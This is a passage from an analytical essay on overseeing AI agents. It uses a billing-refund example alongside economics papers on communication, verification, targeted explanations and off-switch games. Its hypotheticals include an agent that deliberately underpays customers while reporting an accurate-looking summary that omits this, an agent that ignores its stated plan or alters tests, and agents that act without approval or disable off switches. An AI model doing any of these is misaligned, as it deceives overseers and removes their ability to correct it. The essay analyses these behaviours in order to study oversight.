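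The threshold never rises above 0.289, the limit in the refund example, no matter how much the agent knows. She should still ignore an agent more biased than that.

The illustration assumes that the facts are unrelated and equally important. If one rounding error explains a hundred overcharges, she may learn nearly everything from a few bits, and deciding for herself looks much better than the table suggests. The same holds if only a handful of facts matter and the agent knows which ones. The illustration also rules out disasters, such as deleting the customer database, because it assumes the agent always misses by *b*. The assumption that each bit describes a single fact matters less. A code that combined several facts in each bit would do slightly better, but no ten-bit report could bring the threshold for 100 facts below about 0.27.

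Even an agent with no bias may not report honestly. In *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, Bloedel and Segal (2019) study a receiver for whom attention takes effort. They find that a sender who shares the receiver's preferences will still exaggerate, so both gain if the sender can commit in advance to how it will report. A billing agent that wants only what is best for the company might mark a moderate problem as urgent to make sure its overseer reads about it.

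The decisions may also have to fit together, which the illustration ignores. *Rational Inattention and Organizational Focus* (Dessein, Galeotti and Santos, 2016) models an organization whose members can either follow a plan fixed in advance or adapt their tasks to what they learn, but if they adapt, they have to tell each other. When attention is scarce, the best organization coordinates only a few tasks by communication, and those tasks perform better than the others. This suggests a third option for the overseer, besides reading about a decision or leaving it to the agent. She can discuss two or three parts of the job with the agent and have it do the rest by a standard procedure.

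### Explaining and listening both take effort

The illustration assumes that the overseer can absorb ten bits without effort, but real reports take work to write and to read. Dewatripont and Tirole (2004), in *Modes of Communication*, give the example of a new theorem with a thirty-page proof. A trained reader with enough time can check the proof, but a reader with one minute learns nothing from it and can only ask whether its author is likely to be right. Whether a claim is cheap talk therefore depends partly on how much effort the writer puts into explaining it and the reader puts into following it.

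In their model, the sender chooses an effort *x* and the receiver an effort *y*, both between 0 and 1, and the receiver understands the message with probability *xy*. Each bears the burden of their own effort. Either side's effort is more useful when the other side tries harder, so when one cuts back, the other does too. If getting started also takes a fixed amount of extra effort, a small drop in either side's interest can end communication.

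The outcome depends on what the receiver needs the message for. In "supervisory" decisions she only chooses between a proposal and the status quo, and she could approve the proposal without understanding it. In "executive" decisions she can't use the proposal unless she understands it. A journal editor who accepts the theorem makes a supervisory decision, whereas a colleague who wants to extend it has to follow the proof. The head of billing's approval is supervisory, but it becomes executive if she has to defend the refunds to the board or integrate the repair with other teams' changes.

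Let α be the probability that the proposal is good for her. She gains *r*<sub>H</sub> if it is good and gets *r*<sub>L</sub>, a negative number, if it is bad. She will approve it without reading anything if α is above

$$\alpha^* = \frac{-r_L}{r_H - r_L}.$$

Suppose a good repair gives her a payoff of 1 and a bad one gives her −1, so α\* is 50%. The agent gets 1 from any approval and doesn't know whether the repair suits her. Suppose also that an effort of *x* reduces the payoff of whoever makes it by *x*³/3. While α is below 50%, the agent has to convince her, and both choose an effort equal to α. At α = 49%, she understands the report 24% of the time, and her average payoff, net of effort, is 0.078.

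At α = 51% she would approve the repair without reading an explanation. The agent then has no reason to give one, since it could only lead her to reject the repair, and her average gain drops to 0.02. She was better off with an agent that she trusted slightly less, and her average gain doesn't return to its earlier level until α reaches about 54%.

If the decision were executive, the agent would still have to explain the repair at α = 51%, and she would gain 0.088. She could get the same result by committing to reject any repair she hasn't understood. With these numbers, that rule leaves her better off until α is about 56%. Above that, she would reject too many good repairs because she didn't understand them.

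The overseer has another remedy if the agent knows whether the repair is good. She can treat a missing explanation as a bad sign, so that the agent has to work at explaining the good repairs. At α = 51% she would gain 0.173. But approving everything unread is also an equilibrium in this case, so the outcome depends on what the overseer and the agent expect of each other. An overseer who has approved fifty unexplained repairs in a row will find it hard to start treating a missing explanation as a bad sign.

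Dewatripont and Tirole cite psychology experiments that fit the model. People study a message more carefully if they expect to explain it to a friend or answer questions about it later, and less carefully if they are one of several evaluators. A company that wants careful approvals might therefore do better to make one person explain each decision than to add a second signature.

### When signs of credibility can replace content

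A reader who doesn't follow the content can still look at what psychologists call cues, such as the sender's expertise, record or endorsements. Dewatripont and Tirole find that cues sometimes replace reading and sometimes encourage it. Suppose the overseer isn't yet willing to approve a proposal unread. If a cue counts against the agent, she reads less, because she is unlikely to be persuaded. If it counts moderately in the agent's favour, she reads more. If it is so favourable that she would approve the proposal unread, she stops reading and the agent stops explaining.

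The model can also explain why bad news sometimes makes people read more. A participant in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) recalled that an AI system had cited an article that didn't exist, which was a reminder to verify things and put in more effort. In the model, this should happen when a failure moves someone from approving work unread to doubting it. A further failure might make them read less. In Dewatripont and Tirole's version with two rounds of communication, a receiver who doesn't understand the first round infers that the sender probably isn't trying, and she may stop listening.

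Relying on cues can be reasonable if they are strong enough for the stakes. By the formula for α\*, if a bad repair does 99 times as much harm as a good one does good, she should approve a repair unread only if she is at least 99% sure it is good. If she starts by treating every success rate for the agent as equally likely, she would need to see 98 successes in a row to be that sure about the next repair. Those successes must be on repairs of the same kind, because 98 easy repairs are much weaker evidence about a hard one.

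The agent must also be unable to fake the cue. Dewatripont and Tirole assume that only a credible sender can produce a good cue. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* relied on weaker evidence. They took an agent's plan as a guide to how it had worked and its test results as a sign that the code was correct, and they mostly skimmed. An agent can write a sensible plan and not follow it. Test results are better evidence if the agent can't change the tests.

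The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* adjusted their oversight to the stakes and to their confidence in the AI, roughly as the formula recommends. They also adjusted it to how much time they had and how interesting they found the task, neither of which makes an error less likely or less harmful.

Length is a particularly bad guide to how candid a report is. Dewatripont and Tirole observe that managers sometimes give a board of directors masses of minor information to keep it away from the sensitive issues, and that patent attorneys cite many mildly relevant patents so that a hurried examiner won't concentrate on the closest ones. Sending too little information would look suspicious.

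One of their examples shows how well this can work. Suppose that 80% of repairs are good, that gains and losses are again 1, and that the overseer has time for one page. Half of all repairs take one page to judge and half take two. Only the agent knows which are which, and it also knows which repairs are good. It sends one clear page for each good repair that needs only one, and two pages for all the others, including every bad repair. The overseer can't judge a two-page report in the time she has, but two-thirds of the repairs with two-page reports are good (40% of all repairs, against 20% that are bad), so she approves them all. If she had time for two pages, she would catch every bad repair.

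### Checkers with too little time

The head of billing does the checking, but if a faulty repair gets through, her employer loses more than she does. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker in this position in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. She can do a task herself, hand it to an AI system without checking the result, or hand it over and check. If she finds an error, she redoes the task.

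In the main numerical example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. She gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, so the difference to her is 14. Handing over a task unchecked lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points, which loses her 1.4 on average. If she is too poor a checker for checking to be worthwhile, she will hand over any task that would take her more than 1.4 of effort. Her employer has 26 at stake and bears only 30% of the burden of her effort, so it would never want her to hand over a task unchecked within the range of effort the example allows.

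The worker's behaviour changes abruptly, because in the model she has no reason to hand over only some of her tasks. Suppose a task takes her 1 unit of effort. If she is a poor checker, she does it herself. As her checking improves, she switches to handing it over and checking the result. She switches when she can catch about 35% of the AI's errors, and the success rate then falls slightly, from 75% to 74.1%. The effort she saves makes up for this from her point of view but not from her employer's, and the success rate stays below 75% until her checking improves further.

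A better AI system can do more damage. If its success rate rises from 65% to 70%, a worker loses only 0.7 by handing over a task unchecked. A poor checker who would lose 1 by doing the task herself now hands it over, and the task's success rate falls from 75% to 70%. Her decision is rational, but her employer is worse off.

Huang and colleagues then limit the worker's time. With a time budget of 0.6, she can't do a task that takes 1. If she is also a weak checker, she hands the task over unchecked, and the success rate falls to 65%. A good checker can still check, though in some cases with less effort than before. This treats the choice between doing the task and handing it over as all or nothing. If the worker can divide a stream of such tasks, the same budget lets her do 60% of them, and the success rate falls only to 71%.

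Huang and colleagues show how real data could supply the model's inputs, using the records of one clinician who read chest X-rays. A reading counted as a success only if it matched the experts on all 14 possible findings. Over 38 cases, the clinician alone succeeded 44.7% of the time, the AI alone 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI's help 39.5%. The clinician took about a third less time per case with the AI's help but, by the model's formulas, caught only about 9% of its errors. This is the pattern the theory predicts for a weak checker, though one clinician and 38 cases can't confirm the theory, and the paper doesn't claim that they do.

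An employer that can observe checking can pay for it directly. Huang and colleagues find that this makes more workers check and reduces the number of cases in which AI lowers quality. But the reward has to be for real checking. If the employer pays for the time a log stays open on a worker's screen, workers will leave logs open without reading them.

### Human checking as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply a similar argument to the whole economy. They expect the cost of having AI do a task to keep falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result depends on people:

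$$\text{cost to verify} = \text{wage} \times \frac{\text{time until the outcome is known}}{\text{experience}}.$$

A programmer learns about some errors within milliseconds, while a venture capitalist may wait years to find out whether an investment was good. An experienced checker can anticipate the outcome sooner but charges more. If twice the experience halves the time she needs but triples her wage, each check costs 50% more.

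Catalini and colleagues consider a task safe to automate only if AI does it more cheaply than a person and someone can verify the result for less than the check is worth. Tasks that meet only the first condition fall into what they call the "runaway risk zone". Firms still have reason to automate them, because the savings are immediate and others bear much of the risk. Catalini and colleagues also expect experienced checkers to become scarcer, because people learn to judge work by doing it and AI is taking over the junior jobs in which they used to learn.

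The paper's main measure of risk is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. This can mislead because it ignores whether they are the same tasks. If AI can cheaply do half of all tasks and people can afford to verify only the other half, the gap is zero, even though people can't afford to verify any of the AI's work. Safety depends on the overlap between the two groups, which the paper defines separately as the "verifiable share".

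The cost formula also counts waiting as work. If the effect of the billing repair shows up on next month's bills, the formula counts a month of the checker's time, adjusted for experience, even if she spends only an hour on verification. Catalini and colleagues justify this by saying she is answerable for any hidden error throughout the month. That seems reasonable for a repair that could do serious damage in the meantime, but less so for one the company could easily reverse.

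Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, considers institutions such as patent offices, courts and journals, which have to review whatever outsiders submit. They can review it properly only if

$$V \times L \le C,$$

where *V* is the number of submissions, *L* the time each one needs and *C* the reviewers' total time. He describes the rule as an uncalibrated hypothesis, but cites evidence from patent offices that points the same way. After promotions that cut the hours allowed per application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

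Naito uses a calculation to argue that more accurate AI won't solve the problem. If AI triples the number of applications to an agency and better screening halves its error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. For example, if 1,000 applications led to 20 harmful approvals, 3,000 applications at half the error rate would lead to 30. The error rate would have to fall by two-thirds to keep the number at 20.

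The calculation assumes that reviewers stay as careful as before. Suppose that 10% of the original applications contained a dangerous error and that reviewers caught 80% of those, which gives the same 20 harmful approvals. AI then triples the number of applications and halves the share with an error to 5%. If reviewers still catch 80%, 30 harmful applications get through. But the same staff now have a third of the time for each application, and if they catch only 60%, 60 get through, three times the original number, even though the applications are better.

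Whether 30 harmful approvals are worse than 20 also depends on what else the agency approves. If useful approvals have tripled, each approval is half as likely to be harmful, and the public may be better off. Naito argues that the total number of failures matters, rather than the rate, where errors cause severe or irreversible harm. This argument is easier to accept for a drug that kills people than for a patent that a court can later cancel.

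Hiring more reviewers doesn't help for long if the work keeps growing at a compound rate. At 30% growth a year, doubling the staff postpones overload by 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in workload postpones it by only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth does more, so Naito recommends limits on how much each person can submit. His argument applies only where outsiders control the volume of work. The head of billing decides how many agents to run, so if she can't keep up with their reports, she can run fewer.

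## Which facts a compressed report leaves out

If the head of billing runs fewer agents, she has more time for each report, but every report still has to leave out most of what the agent knows. The natural policy is to leave out the facts whose omission makes the summary least inaccurate. This works well for giving her a general idea of what the agent did, but it can fail badly at showing her something she would object to, because that may be a very small part of what the agent did.

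### How the measure of error decides what stays in

Compression is "lossy" if nobody can recover the original from the compressed version. A JPEG photograph takes up little space partly because the format discards fine variations in colour, which people hardly notice. Its designers had to decide which errors mattered. They chose the ones people can see, and would have produced a different format if they had chosen others.

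The usual choice for numbers is the average squared error. Suppose a report covers three unrelated quantities that follow bell curves, with variances of 16, 4 and 1, and that it can use three bits per set of three. In information theory, the best code for a long series of such sets gives each quantity

$$\text{bits} = \max\left(0,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{D}\right),$$

where σ² is the quantity's variance and *D* is a cut-off that makes the bits add up to the total. Here *D* is 1, so the quantity with a variance of 16 gets two bits, the one with a variance of 4 gets one, and the one with a variance of 1 gets none. In the earlier ten-bit illustration all the facts varied equally, so it made no difference which ones the agent left out. When they vary unequally, the ones that vary least go first.

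Rare facts vary little from case to case. A yes-or-no fact that is true in a share *p* of cases has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 if it is true half the time and about 0.01 if it is true once in a hundred. If an agent takes 10,000 steps and switches off logging in one of them, the sentence "the agent edited files and ran tests" can accurately describe the other 9,999 steps while leaving that one out.

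In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) distinguishes an explanation's average error from its worst-case error, which is its largest error on any input. To keep the worst-case error small, a summary has to include rare facts that have large effects. But both measures compare the summary with what the agent does, and an overseer also needs to check whether what the agent does matches what she wants.

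### An accurate summary that misses the dispute

Suppose the agent proposes a rule for the refunds. Every overcharged customer gets $30. Half of them are on annual plans and get $20 more, and a tenth have closed their accounts and get $10 more. Former customers should get $30 more, not $10, because the fault also charged them for closing their accounts. The agent knows this but prefers to pay them less, since they rarely dispute a refund. Whether a customer is on an annual plan is unrelated to whether they have closed their account. The head of billing has time to read only the average refund and the effect of one of these two facts on a customer's refund.

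Annual plans contribute 20² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 100 to the variance of the refunds, and closed accounts contribute 10² × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9. A summary that describes the effect of annual plans therefore accounts for 100/109, or 92%, of the variation. It is by far the better summary, and she agrees with everything in it about plans.

The summary helps her only slightly. The average refund is $41 and she thinks it should be $43, so she can add $2 to everyone's refund. That lowers her average squared error from 40 to 36, but former customers are still $18 short and everyone else is $2 over. A summary that described closed accounts instead would have accounted for only 8% of the variation, but she could have used it to raise former customers' refunds from $10 to $30, which would have removed the error completely.

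A summary designed for the worst case might not help either. Suppose 1% of the customers are businesses, which get $60 more, and she agrees with that too. This adds only about 36 to the variance, so a summary with a low average error would still describe annual plans. One with a low worst-case error would describe businesses instead, and it too would leave out closed accounts.

### Choosing what the explanation covers

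Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, analyze this problem in general. An agent, such as a lender, chooses a function *f* that turns facts *x* about a person into a prediction, such as the chance that the person will repay a loan. The function may have too many parameters for the overseer to take in. She sees only an "explanation" of it, a linear regression of its predictions on a few variables *x*<sub>S</sub>:

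$$\beta(f) = \arg\min_{\beta}\ E\big[(f(x) - x_S\cdot\beta)^2\big].$$

The coefficients β describe how the prediction changes, on average, with each chosen variable. She can require particular values for them, and the agent can then use any function that meets the requirement.

Let *f*<sub>A</sub> be the function the agent would choose if left alone, *f*<sub>P</sub> the one the overseer would choose, and β<sub>A</sub> and β<sub>P</sub> their explanations. If losses are squared errors and the two parties differ only in the predictions they want, she requires β<sub>P</sub> and the agent chooses

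$$\hat f(x) = x_S\cdot\beta_P + \big[f_A(x) - x_S\cdot\beta_A\big].$$

The agent complies fully on the part the overseer can see and leaves the rest as it would have been without her requirement, because the two parts add separately to its squared error. It also can't evade the requirement by replacing one of her variables with a close substitute, since the regression would pick up the substitute's effect.

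The overseer's loss is the part of the disagreement that the explanation can't express:

$$\min_{\beta}\ E\big[(f_A(x) - f_P(x) - x_S\cdot\beta)^2\big].$$

She should therefore choose the variables that best explain *f*<sub>A</sub> − *f*<sub>P</sub>, the difference between the agent's preferences and hers. Blattner and colleagues call this a "targeted" explanation. Many existing explanation tools instead select the variables that best explain *f*<sub>A</sub> itself. This preserves the most information about the agent's function, but much of it may concern things she would have done the same way. In the refund example, *f*<sub>A</sub> varies mostly with the plan, while *f*<sub>A</sub> − *f*<sub>P</sub> depends only on whether the account is closed.

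For some concerns, the targeted explanation is easy to find. Suppose a company objects when a hiring manager's algorithm gives men higher scores than women on average. The explanation should use the variables that best predict an applicant's sex, even if they are poor predictors of future performance. If résumé gaps are more common among women, the company should ask how the algorithm treats gaps. An explanation of how it treats college degrees might describe the scores better, but the manager could still have the algorithm penalize gaps heavily. The best choice of variables also depends on the exact objection. If the company objects to the square of the difference in scores, variables that predict both sex and performance may work better.

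In other cases the explanation makes no difference. A hospital and a software vendor may agree on how likely each kind of patient is to have a disease but care about different mixes of patients. If the vendor has plenty of data, a sufficiently flexible model can be accurate for every kind of patient, so the vendor's best model is also the hospital's. Requiring a simple model would create a conflict, because the vendor would have to give up accuracy on some patients and would choose the ones the hospital cares about more than the vendor does.

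A precise explanation can also help people exploit the system it describes. If customers learned that closing an account added $30 to the refund, some would close their accounts. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026) recommends giving regulators, auditors and qualified researchers controlled access to detailed information about algorithms, so that the public can't use it to game the system.

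### When to insist on a simple rule

The overseer could instead ban complex functions and allow only a linear rule with a few variables. She could then read the whole rule and dictate every coefficient, so the agent's preferences would no longer matter. But she would also lose everything the agent knows about the other variables. Blattner and colleagues prove that a complex function with an explanation is better for her if and only if

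$$\min_{\beta}\ E\big[(f_A - f_P - x_S\cdot\beta)^2\big] \;<\; \min_{\beta}\ E\big[(f_P - x_S\cdot\beta)^2\big],$$

where the variables on the two sides may differ. In words, the disagreement has to be easier to explain than the function she wants.

For the refunds, the best simple rule with one fact pays $53 to customers on annual plans and $33 to everyone else.

| Arrangement | Her average squared error |
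|---|---|
| The agent's rule, unchanged | 40 |
| The agent's rule, with an explanation of annual plans | 36 |
| The agent's rule, with an explanation of closed accounts | 0 |
| A simple rule based on annual plans, which she sets | 81 |

The simple rule is the worst of the four because it ignores closed accounts. It would be the best if she wanted refunds to depend only on the plan and the agent had added twenty small adjustments. A simple rule would then give her exactly what she wanted, whereas an explanation that covered one adjustment would leave the other nineteen in place. So a simple rule makes sense when the overseer wants something simple and the disagreement is complicated. Otherwise, it makes sense only if the disagreement is about as large as the whole function she is trying to get right.

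### The lending study

Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on about 300,000 US credit records of people who opened a credit card in 2012. They trained a credit-scoring model on 80% of the records and evaluated it on the rest. The model used 518 variables to predict a borrower's chance of avoiding default for two years, and a lender approved anyone whose predicted chance was at least 85%. A regulator wanted the average scores of minority and non-minority borrowers to be closer together. The scores didn't use group membership, which the researchers inferred from names and addresses.

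The regulator could see a regression on the five variables that best predicted repayment (in the general explanation) or group membership (in the targeted one). The researchers used a shortcut to choose each set, because trying every set of five would have taken too long. The table shows how much more likely non-minority applicants were to be approved, how much higher their average score was, and how much of the variation in repayment the model explained (calculated from the reported errors).

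| Credit-scoring model | Approval gap, percentage points | Score gap, percentage points | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, unregulated | 4.5 | 10.1 | 28% |
| Complex, with a general explanation | 0.9 | 4.6 | 21% |
| Complex, with a targeted explanation | 0.0 | 4.0 | 21% |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 6.2 | 15% |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 3.5 | 12% |
| Complex, chosen by the regulator | −2.3 | 0.9 | 17% |

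The targeted explanation removed the approval gap with almost no extra loss of accuracy. Simple models did worse, but not as badly as the paper's introduction suggests. The introduction says a simple model reduced the gap by only 1.0 percentage point, but in the results the gap fell *to* 1.0 points if the regulator chose the simple model and to 1.8 if the lender did. The main drawback of simple models in this study was that they predicted repayment poorly.

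The approval gap also makes targeting look more important than it was. The regulator in the model cares about the score gap, which was only slightly smaller with the targeted explanation (4.0 points) than with the general one (4.6). Her loss is the squared prediction error plus a weight times the score gap, and the reported results imply a weight of about 0.31. Using that weight, we estimate that the general explanation achieved about 57% of the improvement she would get from choosing the complex model herself, and the targeted explanation about 66%. The regulator's simple model was roughly as bad for her as no regulation.

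The general explanation did so well partly because its variables also carried some information about group membership. It relied on histories of late payment and debt collection, while the targeted explanation added variables such as average credit limits, which reflect people's access to credit. The two explanations shared two of their five variables. In the refund example, by contrast, the plan contains no information about whether the account is closed.

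A second test left even less room for targeting to help, because the regulator cared only about how well scores would predict defaults in a recession. The researchers assumed that 50,000 recently rejected applicants would all default in a recession and all repay in good times. The general explanation cut the squared error in a recession from 0.178 to 0.156, and the targeted one cut it by less than 0.001 more. Both explanations included signs of past credit trouble. So the study gives good evidence that an overseer can do better with a complex model and a short explanation than with a simple model, but weaker evidence that the explanation must be targeted.

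### If the overseer doesn't know where to look

A regulator worried about discrimination knows what to ask about, but the head of billing may not know that closed accounts are the problem. If she did, she might need only a brief report to deal with it.

If she has only probabilities for what the agent might want, the best explanation in the model is the one that leaves the least disagreement unexplained on average. Suppose she suspects that the agent's figure is wrong by $20 for either annual plans or closed accounts. Missing an error about plans would leave a disagreement of 100 unexplained, and missing one about closed accounts would leave 36. She should ask about closed accounts only if she thinks an error there is at least 2.8 times as likely as an error about plans.

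If she doesn't suspect the agent of a particular bias, she may do best with the general summary. Suppose the facts are unrelated and she expects the agent to be off by a similar proportion on each. The facts that contribute most to the refunds also contribute most to the expected disagreement, so the targeted summary is the same as the general one. Targeting helps only to the extent that she knows something about the agent's bias beyond how much each fact matters to its decisions.

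Blattner and colleagues also assume that the overseer knows how the facts relate to the outcome, and that her only limitation is that she can't read the agent's function. They do this to separate the effect of complexity from the effect of private information, and they say that the general model can include both. But the lending study depends heavily on this assumption. To set the required coefficients, the researchers first trained the regulator's own ideal model on all 518 variables. A regulator who had that model could tell the lender to use it. The head of billing has no such model, and she hired the agent because she didn't know what the refunds should be.

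The explanation in the lending study is also guaranteed to be honest, because the researchers calculated it from the lender's function. A billing agent that writes its own report can choose what to mention, and a later section covers experiments on what AI models leave out. The head of billing could check the refund rule without relying on the report by having someone run the rule on old accounts and compare the refunds for different kinds of customers. She can't check the agent's three-day search for the fault this way, because the search isn't a function she can run on other cases.

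She could also find a disagreement she didn't anticipate by waiting to see what happens. If former customers start to complain, she will learn that something is wrong with their refunds. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) points out that outcomes are an imprecise guide, because they depend on luck as well as on the algorithm. A lender with a sensible scoring model may suffer many defaults because the economy turned down. Outcomes also reveal a problem only after the harm has happened. The paper sees an advantage in algorithms here, because a regulator can inspect them after training and before anyone uses them, which isn't possible with decisions left to human discretion. Inspection can take more work than counting defaults, but complaints would be a particularly poor guide in this example, since the agent underpaid former customers precisely because they rarely complain.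 The overseer could also have a second AI system look for something to dispute and then check only the disputed step, as a later section discusses.

### Errors somewhere and errors that matter

Even a perfectly chosen explanation is wrong about something if it is much simpler than what it explains. Rao proves this with Kolmogorov complexity, written *K*(*f*), which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes the function *f*. His Complexity Gap Theorem covers any explanation *g* that is significantly simpler than the model *f*, meaning that

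$$K(g) < K(f) - c$$

for a constant *c* that depends only on the kind of computer. There is then at least one input *x* for which *g*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*). The proof takes two lines. If *g* and *f* agreed on every input, the short program for *g* would also compute *f*. But then *K*(*f*) couldn't be larger than *K*(*g*).

The theorem doesn't identify the input or limit how often such inputs occur. Suppose the refund rule has a long clause about customers who pay in a currency the company stopped accepting years ago. A summary that omits the clause misstates the rule but still gives the correct result for every customer. Its average error is zero, because the average covers only inputs that occur. This is an exception to Rao's further claim that any simpler explanation must have an average error above zero.

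The guaranteed error can also be tiny. Rao shows that the worst-case error of a simpler explanation is at least the smallest possible difference between two outputs, which for refunds is one cent. He concludes from results like this that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. The theorem rules out explanations that are both much simpler than the model and exactly right everywhere, but it doesn't show that the remaining error has to be large enough to matter. That depends on the model and on what the explanation is for.

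Both one-fact summaries of the refund rule are simpler than the rule, so the theorem applies to both. The summary that covers closed accounts is off by $10 for every customer, because it averages over plans. The one that covers annual plans is off by $9 for former customers and $1 for the rest. An auditor scoring them for accuracy would rate the annual-plan summary much higher, but only the closed-account summary lets the head of billing correct the refunds.

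Rao suggests that the requirements for an explanation should depend on its purpose. A requirement would specify which inputs matter, how much error is acceptable on them and what form the explanation may take. An explanation that must be right about only some inputs is never harder to provide than one that must be right about all of them, and may be far easier. The head of billing could ask for the exact refund due to each kind of former customer, and the agent could answer in a sentence.

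## Limited messages between a human and an AI that share a goal

In the refund example, the agent underpaid former customers because it wanted to. If it instead wanted exactly what the head of billing wants, each would still know things the other doesn't and could pass on only some of them. Researchers have studied this case by asking when an AI that is trying to help should let a human stop it.

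### The off-switch game

The starting point is a simple game from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). An agent is considering one action, such as installing a repair. It can act at once, wait for the human's approval, or switch itself off. Acting at once stands for anything that bypasses the human, including disabling an off switch. The action is worth *U* to her, and switching off is worth 0. She knows *U*, but the agent has only a probability distribution for it. The agent tries to maximize her payoff, so both receive the same payoff.

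A rational human approves the action exactly when *U* is positive. Waiting is therefore worth the average of the larger of *U* and 0, which is never less than the agent can get by choosing for itself:

$$E[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(E[U],0).$$

Suppose the agent thinks a repair has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, while waiting is worth 8 because she blocks the repair when it is bad. Even if the agent were 99% sure the repair was good, it would gain a little by waiting.

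The advantage shrinks if she makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth 8 − 12*e*, so the agent should act alone if she is wrong more than a third of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. Designers could make an agent defer more by making it less sure of what people want, but an agent that is less sure than its evidence warrants is also less useful.

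An agent can be uncertain about a human's preferences because her messages are limited. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon's *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a human who sends the agent a list of her choices between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The agent estimates her preferences from the list, but even a long list shows only which recipes she likes better, not by how much. In this model, the agent has a reason to leave its off switch alone only if it remains uncertain about her preferences.

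In all of this, the human knows everything the agent knows that bears on the decision. But the head of billing doesn't know whether the repair works, which the agent spent three days finding out.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. The state of the world is random, and the human and the agent each observe part of it. The agent then acts, waits or switches itself off. If it waits, the human approves the action or stops it. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action went ahead. Garber and colleagues look for the pair of policies, one for each side, with the highest average payoff.

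In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The agent has some code for the job, which is either legacy code that works only on 1.0 or modern code that works only on 2.0, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following:

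| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crashes the computer) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the agent always waits, she must decide from her version number alone. She refuses the code on 1.0, where it is worth −1 on average, and approves it on 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. Under the best pair of policies, the agent runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, while she answers as before. The average payoff is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

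The outcome differs only when she has version 1.0 and the code is legacy. She would have refused that code for fear that it was modern, although it would have worked. On version 2.0 she would have approved the legacy code anyway. By acting alone, the agent bypasses a refusal that she would have withdrawn if she had known the code was legacy.

Under this policy, she can also infer from a request for approval that the code is modern, because the agent never asks about legacy code. Here that only confirms her answer, but in another of the paper's examples, what she infers from a request changes it. The human and the agent each see one of two coins, and the action is worth 2 if the coins differ and −1 if they match. If the agent always asks, her own coin doesn't help her decide, and she always approves because approving is worth 0.5 on average. If the agent acts alone when its coin shows heads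 and asks only when it shows tails, the request becomes a one-bit message that its coin shows tails. She then approves if her own coin shows heads and refuses if it shows tails, which raises the average payoff to 0.75.

Garber and colleagues prove that the agent can always wait without lowering the best payoff if the human observes everything the agent observes, and that it never needs to wait if it observes everything the human observes. Both results hold even if neither of them knows the full state. However, telling the human more doesn't always make the agent defer more.

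In a variant of the file example, there are three versions (1.0, 1.1 and 2.0) and two new types of code:

| Her system | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she knows only the first digit of her version, the agent does best to wait every time, and the average payoff is 1. If she knows the full number, the agent does best to run type A code without asking, and the average payoff is 4/3, compared with 7/6 if it always waited.

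This happens because what the human and the agent can observe determines the sets of states in which they can run the code. Once she knows the full version number, they can run it in every state except the one worth −5, which they couldn't do before. To do this, the agent has to run type A code without asking, because she would refuse it on version 1.0. New information adds sets to choose from, and the best one may require the agent to defer more or less often. Making the agent better informed can therefore also make it defer more, as in an example with a bug-fixing assistant.

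### How one more message can reduce deference

Garber and colleagues let each side send one message without penalty, chosen from a fixed list, before anyone acts. A longer list can't lower the best joint payoff, because both sides can ignore the additions. If the agent's list is long enough to report everything it observed, the human can make every decision and the agent can always wait. Two messages are enough in the first file example. If the agent can send "legacy" or "modern", the human makes the right choice in all four states and the payoff rises from 7/4 to 2.

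When the list of messages is too short, adding one can drastically reduce deference. Suppose a fault is either the common kind or one of two rare kinds, each with a probability of 1%, and the billing agent finds out which. The head of billing knows which of four equally likely situations the company is in. The table, adapted from an example in the paper, gives the value of installing the repair. Not installing it is worth 0. One entry is 1.5 instead of 1, because the original numbers leave two of the agent's policies tied.

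| Company's situation | Rare fault X (1%) | Rare fault Y (1%) | Common fault (98%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | −1,000 | −1 |
| 2 | −1,000 | 500 | −1 |
| 3 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

If the agent can't send a message, it does best to ask the human every time. She approves only in situation 4, where the repair is good whatever the fault, and the average payoff is 7.45. If the agent can choose between two messages, it does best to use them for the two rare faults and to repair the common fault without asking. The average payoff rises to 9.83, but the agent now asks in only 2% of cases. With three messages, it can also name the common fault, so it can go back to asking every time, and the average payoff rises to 10.32.

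With two messages, the agent could still ask every time, but it would have to use the same message for the common fault and one of the rare ones, say Y. She would then approve only in situations 2 and 4, because a repair in situation 1 or 3 would be too dangerous if the fault were Y. That would avoid some small losses on common faults but also block some small gains, and the payoff would be 9.71.

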